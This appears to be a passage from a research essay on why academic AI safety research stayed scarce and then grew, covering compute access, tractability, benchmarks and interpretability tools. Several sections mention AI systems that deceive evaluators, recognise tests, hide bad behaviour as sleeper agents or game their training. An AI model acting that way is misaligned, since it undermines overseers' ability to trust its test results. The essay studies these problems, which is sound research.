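That survey took place before the boom in language models. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics what computing power they could use, and published the results in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI experiments, for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computing power online. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so people frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to respond.

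More recent data look similar. In Hao and colleagues' collection, accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The real number is probably higher, since among authors whose answers could be compared with their papers, 46% reported using more GPUs than the paper stated and only 15% reported using fewer.

### What four GPUs can do

Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of safety research. The table separates work that a typical university group can do from work that needs far more computing power or a company's permission.

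| Research | Main requirement | Possible for a typical university group? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a small open-weight model | The model's weights and a few GPUs | Yes |
| Red-teaming a public chatbot | Paid access to the chatbot | Usually |
| Testing an alignment method on an open-weight model | Enough GPUs to adjust the model | Yes, for smaller models |
| Finding out how training data affects a large model's values | Training several large models from scratch | Rarely |
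| Testing an unreleased model or a company's internal safeguards | The company's permission | Only by invitation |

Training a language model from scratch on university hardware quickly becomes impractical as the model gets larger. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100 GPUs, a type common in universities, would take 18 days to train a model with 1 billion parameters and 170 days to train one with 6.9 billion. The leading companies' models are much larger.

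Open-weight models let academics skip this step. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in foundation model research from 2022 to 2024. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* reports that 24% of NeurIPS 2025 papers used open-source language models. Researchers can do much of the most common safety work, such as interpretability and red-teaming, on these models.

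### Does the shortage affect safety more?

Safety research doesn't seem to need more computing power than other AI research. In the closest direct comparison, Hao and colleagues found that papers on security, a category that includes adversarial robustness and privacy, used somewhat fewer GPUs than other foundation model papers, though the difference could be due to chance. Only research on pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, used significantly more. Much of that research aims to make models more capable. A shortage of computing power could therefore push academics towards safety, because testing an existing model takes less computing power than building a better one.

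The timing doesn't fit the explanation either. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and companies produced nearly 90% of such models in 2024. Universities have probably fallen further behind in computing power, but safety's share of conference papers has risen sharply.

People who work in AI don't seem to see computing power as the main obstacle to safety research. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports that 15% of practitioners named computing and other resources as the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, behind human feedback (30%), evaluation (24%) and gaps in theory (22%). Prolific sells human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in that answer ranking first. Practitioners at companies may also have more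 computing power than academics.

We have good reason to doubt all this evidence, because published papers show only the projects that people finished. If a lack of computing power prevents the most ambitious safety research, the published papers will mostly describe work that needed little of it, and we may wrongly conclude that safety research doesn't need much. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware, but we don't know how many of those experiments would be about safety.

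Safety research may also suffer more than other AI research from a lack of access to models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale computing may be able to study smaller models but not to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones. Researchers can often demonstrate a more efficient training method on a small model, but to check whether a company's newest model deceives its users, they need access to that model, because a smaller one may behave differently.

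Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that publicly funded computing favour research that companies might neglect, including interpretability and safety. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Extra GPUs let researchers run bigger experiments on open-weight models, but don't help them examine models that companies keep private. For private models, Besiroglu and colleagues proposed independent audits and structured access, in which a company lets outside researchers study its models under agreed conditions.

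## Tractability, benchmarks and shared methods

Some researchers may have stayed out of safety because they saw no way to make progress on it. People who doubt that AI safety is tractable may mean that it's too early to start, that nobody can measure progress, or that newcomers have no agreed questions and methods to adopt. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a field can have hundreds of open questions but no reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

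### Is it too early?

Economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* reports that he thought people would know more about the problem later, and that resources spent now would not be available then. He also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he compares the situation to 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations or weapons.

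The strength of this argument depends on how much research would improve in the meantime. Suppose better tools and understanding meant that a dollar saved for ten years would buy three times as much useful research. Waiting would then be better unless there was more than a two-in-three chance that people would need the results sooner. If research became only 20% more productive, a chance of more than one in six would justify starting now.

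Hanson allows one exception for "foom", a sudden takeoff in which an AI system becomes far more powerful than anything else. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he writes that this is still the main reason for concern at present, though he thinks it much less likely than his old debating partner Eliezer Yudkowsky does. But people who expect gradual change can also want to start now, if they believe the warning signs have already appeared. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considered the work urgent without thinking a sudden takeoff very likely.

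Hanson's case for waiting was also stronger in 2019 than it is now. He argued that efforts to control AI work best when people have experience with real systems. Researchers can now study such systems, some of which have gamed their training or broken into real computers. Hanson could reply that the dangerous systems of the future will be very different, and they might be. But new researchers take years to train, so if the field waits for unmistakable signs of danger, it may have too few researchers when those signs appear.

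In July 2025, Wiblin interviewed Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. According to Wiblin's summary, Karnofsky thinks safety work used to consist mostly of theory and persuasion, with little feedback, but that there is now plenty of concrete work ready to start. Anthropic recruits people for this work, so Karnofsky has an interest in this being true. The number of recent papers supports his claim that there is plenty to do, but doesn't show how much good the work does.

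### Can anyone measure progress?

Karnofsky is less optimistic about measurement. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he wishes AI safety research worked the way he thinks car safety research mostly does, where researchers test a system and, if it does badly, try another method and test again. He gives four reasons why good test results can mislead. One is the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who hid his use of banned drugs. When an intelligent system behaves well in a test, it is hard to know whether it is safe or only good at hiding what it does.

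This claim applies only to some kinds of safety. Karnofsky accepts in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that testing whether a system uses toxic language is relatively straightforward. Testing is hardest for deception, where the system has a reason to pass the test.

Researchers have since measured even deception. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, presented a training method that made hidden actions about 30 times rarer but didn't eliminate them. The drop might mean that the models had become more honest, or better at noticing tests. When Anthropic researchers translated Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity into text, they found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of ordinary use.

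One answer to Karnofsky is to test investigation methods on cases where somebody knows the truth. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked investigators who didn't know the goal to find it. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, so success is only partly reassuring.

### Is there anything for a newcomer to take up?

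Silva and Oduro, drawing on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe AI safety as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities and has its own terminology. An academic who relied on textbooks and familiar journals could easily have missed its questions. Similarly, Karnofsky says in Wiblin's interview that helping once required being "a conceptual self-starter, theorist mathematician, or a policy person".

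Specialists still disagree about how to divide up the field. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* puts reinforcement learning from human feedback under value learning, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put a well-known paper on the same method under "lack of control enforcement". The postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who drew up the 2025 taxonomy called it "certainly imperfect". One reader replied that their own group had made something similar the year before.

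But people can use a method without agreeing on what to call it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers in their review into eight types of risk and found influential papers with concrete methods for each. One paper provides a benchmark for safe exploration, in which a system must learn by trial and error without doing damage. Another describes how to test whether a concept that people understand, such as stripes, affects an image classifier's answer. All this work was available by November 2023.

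Lists of open questions had existed for even longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in 2016, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was available by 2022. Yet safety was only about 1% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences that year, so good lists clearly weren't enough to bring many researchers in. Silva and Oduro adapted their list of 19 safety subjects from two agendas from 2025, when the field was already growing fast.

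### What caused the jump in 2024?

Safety's share of papers at the three machine learning conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. In Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences, it rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, or from 160 papers to 580. If the share had stayed the same, those conferences would have published about 216 safety papers in 2024, so growth in the total number of papers doesn't explain the other 364 or so.

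The timing depends on when researchers began the work, well before the conference. ICLR usually takes submissions the previous autumn, ICML around January and NeurIPS in May. If a project takes six to twelve months, most papers at the 2023 conferences came from projects that began between autumn 2021 and late 2022. For the 2024 conferences, the period is autumn 2022 to late 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about when the first period ended and the second began.

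Several things changed at about that time, and each should have left a different pattern in the counts.

| Possible cause | When safety papers should increase | Subjects that should grow most |
|---|---|---|
| Capable chat models to study | From the 2024 conferences | Red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training |
| Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama (2023) | From the 2024 conferences, with more in 2025 | Work that needs a model's weights, especially interpretability |
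| New benchmarks and methods | About a year after each release, so at different times for different subjects | Subjects with a new test or tool |
| Public attention | From 2024, and later for people new to the subject | Dangers in the news, such as extinction and deception |
| New money | A year or more after the grants | Subjects and organisations that received grants |

The arrival of capable chat models is the explanation that best fits the growth in safety research. The growth came when this explanation predicts, and red-teaming and alignment training are among the largest subjects. Preprints, which often appear months before a conference paper, show the same timing. A keyword search that counted each safety preprint on arXiv once found 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. A separate search for work on human feedback and related training methods found 43, 275 and 1,010 in the same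 years. The 2023 count, from the first full year after ChatGPT, was more than six times the 2022 count. Keyword searches exaggerate growth when a new term becomes popular, but a change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of an increase this large.

Chat models also changed AI research as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, safety's share at the three machine learning conferences roughly quadrupled, but the share of papers on foundation models in Hao and colleagues' count grew more than tenfold. The new models gave researchers many things to study, and most researchers chose questions unrelated to safety.

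The effects of open-weight models are hard to separate from those of chat models because the two arrived within months of each other. Access to weights seems not to have been the main cause, because interpretability depends on it, yet the share of safety papers on interpretability and monitoring fell between 2020 and 2025. Open weights probably helped with several subjects at once, including alignment training and many kinds of red-teaming.

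Public attention doesn't explain the choice of subjects well. The dangers that made headlines in 2023 are still among the rarest subjects in the conference counts, and ethics research, which also concerns harm from AI, kept a fairly steady share of papers. Paper counts can't rule out that attention made the whole field more respectable and so encouraged every kind of safety research.

Funding is the weakest explanation for the new papers. Most came from authors with no known link to the main safety organisations or funders, and the grants went to different subjects from the papers. One list of published grants includes only about $1 million specifically for interpretability, the subject with the most papers, and about $97 million for evaluations. Nearly all the evaluations money was granted in 2024 and 2025, too late to affect most papers at the 2024 conferences. The list is a rough guide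 because it excludes companies' own spending and leaves some general grants unclassified by subject.

### Do researchers follow the benchmarks?

New benchmarks could have had a different effect, by influencing which safety subjects researchers chose. A benchmark gives a newcomer something to try and a number to beat, and makes the result easy for reviewers to understand. If these advantages strongly influence researchers' choices, subjects that are easy to score should have grown faster than the rest. The table gives approximate paper counts, calculated from the shares Silva and Oduro report.

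| Subjects | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Typical way to judge a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, constraining, training and testing models | 6 | 769 | Success rate of attacks, or score on a benchmark |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 | Automatic scores and human judgement |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | Mathematical proof or argument |

We would expect this pattern if measurability matters. Someone who invents a way to get past a chatbot's safeguards can send the chatbot a fixed list of harmful requests, count how many it answers and compare the total with earlier methods. A theorist who proposes a new account of how goal-directed systems reason has no similar count to compare with earlier work.

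But the availability of chat models would have produced much the same pattern without any benchmarks. Researchers need a chat model to red-team a chatbot, but they can work on agent foundations without a model or a benchmark score. We therefore can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

Automated metrics appear in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers, but this difference is also weak evidence. Nearly every kind of machine learning paper reports scores, so the 94% may show only that safety papers resemble the others at these conferences. The use of metrics also doesn't distinguish fast-growing subjects from slower ones, because only about 135 of the 2,182 safety papers lack them. Even if all 135 were about interpretability, at least 82% of interpretability papers would still use automated metrics.

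Dangerous-capability evaluation is a clearer exception. The tests are usually benchmarks, and a computer can score many of them, yet Silva and Oduro found only 11 such papers in six years. This suggests that ease of scoring is not enough to make a subject popular.

### Interpretability and its tools

In interpretability, for example, researchers released several shared methods and tools between 2020 and 2024. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing *Circuits*, a series of online articles that tried to explain neural networks by tracing how their parts combine into small working units. A series on language models followed in 2021. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

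| Year | Interpretability preprints | All safety preprints | New method or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | Not given | *Circuits* |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | *Transformer Circuits* |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | Gemma Scope |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | Anthropic's circuit tracing |

The two preprint columns come from separate keyword searches, so one isn't an exact subset of the other, but we can compare their growth rates. For several years after *Circuits*, interpretability grew more slowly than safety research in general. From 2021 to 2023, interpretability preprints rose by 81% and all safety preprints by 154%. In 2025, the first full year after Gemma Scope, interpretability preprints rose by 156% and all safety preprints by 74%.

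A downloadable tool therefore seems to have attracted more people than a new way of thinking about neural networks. That would fit the idea that researchers need something ready to use, which would explain why lists of open questions had so little effect.

The conference papers are evidence against this. Interpretability and monitoring made up about 40% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted from 2020 to 2024, but 33% in 2025. Other safety research at the conferences therefore grew faster that year, even as interpretability preprints rose sharply. Some of those preprints may have been meant for conferences in 2026. The preprint search terms are also narrower than the conference category, covering mainly mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. The new tools may have changed how interpretability researchers worked more than how many there were.

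### Why some subjects stay rare

Like dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception are the subject of few papers in both conference counts, and Silva and Oduro found only three papers on model organisms. One possible reason is that work on these subjects is hard to score, but there are others.

Researchers may publish this work elsewhere. Both counts leave out the conferences' tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities would belong. Companies also often describe such tests in their own reports. But interpretability researchers publish a lot outside conferences too. Commenters on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* pointed out that the database had missed articles from Distill and Transformer Circuits, two websites known for interpretability. A former member of the team behind one of them said its monthly updates were also valuable and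 its web pages contained many extra results. Interpretability is nevertheless the largest subject at conferences, so publication elsewhere can explain the shortage only if it is much more common in the rare subjects.

Some safety research needs access that only a company can give, which is a good explanation for the lack of papers on dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. Limited access is a poor explanation for the lack of papers on model organisms, since anyone with a few GPUs can train a small open-weight model to misbehave.

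Other subjects may be too new. Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an early and influential study of models trained to hide bad behaviour, in January 2024, and Apollo Research published its tests for scheming that December. A project begun in response to Apollo's results would probably have been ready for the 2026 conferences, which Silva and Oduro's count doesn't cover. The three-conference count includes two of those conferences and has more than twice as many papers on scheming. Newness is the most convincing explanation for the shortage of papers on scheming, but it is less convincing for model organisms, because almost no papers on them appeared at these conferences in the two years after *Sleeper Agents*.

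### What benchmarks leave out

Even if benchmarks bring people into safety research, they may draw those people towards problems that are easy to score. Researchers score a sparse autoencoder, for instance, on how accurately it reproduces a model's internal activity and on how few features it needs. They can improve both scores without finding out whether the tool would help anyone catch a deceptive model.

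Silva and Oduro provide some evidence of this. Only 1.1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% carry out an audit. For ethics papers, the figures are 10.5%, 4.8% and 4.9%. Karnofsky's main worry was that success in testing may not carry over to the real world, and very few safety papers study what happens there.

In interpretability, the largest safety subject, 2% of abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. The figure is 22% for red-teaming and 17% for alignment training, the next two largest subjects, and the average is 11%. Auditing has the highest figure, 46%, but only 13 papers. Silva and Oduro's claim that the largest safety subjects are the least concerned with people is therefore true of interpretability, but not of red-teaming or alignment training.

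The subject itself, like benchmark scores, can draw researchers away from what matters. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* mainly blames academic incentives, but also argues that language models are so complicated and poorly understood that researchers can find an almost unlimited number of new and enjoyable things to write about. It contrasts this with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's stated aim to "achieve enough understanding to be (reliably) useful". On this view, safety research has become almost too easy to start. A large number of papers would then show that the subject is easy to publish on, but would be little evidence of whether the main problems are closer to a solution.

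Without benchmarks, a field can spend years on ideas that don't work. A shared test lets a student discover in a week that a promising defence fails. But researchers can forget what the test was meant to measure, which is especially dangerous because some safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. This danger may grow as AI agents take over more research, because agents like those of Chen and colleagues need a score to work towards and can cheaply produce hundreds of attempts to improve it.

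### Less work or different work?

Doubts about tractability probably explain much of safety's low share of AI research before 2023. Few systems then showed the problems that safety researchers were supposed to solve, and the share rose soon after such systems appeared. The lack of agreed research questions matters less, since published lists of them had made little difference. Difficulty of measurement seems to affect which safety subjects researchers choose more than whether they choose safety.

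None of this explains much about the share today. Even if new models, tools and tests caused the entire rise at the three machine learning conferences, from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025, that would explain why the share used to be lower but not why it hasn't reached, say, 20%.

Hanson's argument is the only one here that would justify less work, and even he recommends saving resources for later. If tests can't distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one, that is a strong reason to develop better tests. Experienced researchers could help newcomers who can't find a suitable question by writing down more questions and releasing the tools to go with them.

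An individual researcher can still reasonably stay out of safety research. Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of progress on AI deception, and a good chance of improving cancer scans, doesn't have to work on deception just because it matters more. Others may decide that technical research is the wrong approach and try to reduce the danger another way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered agent foundations, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.
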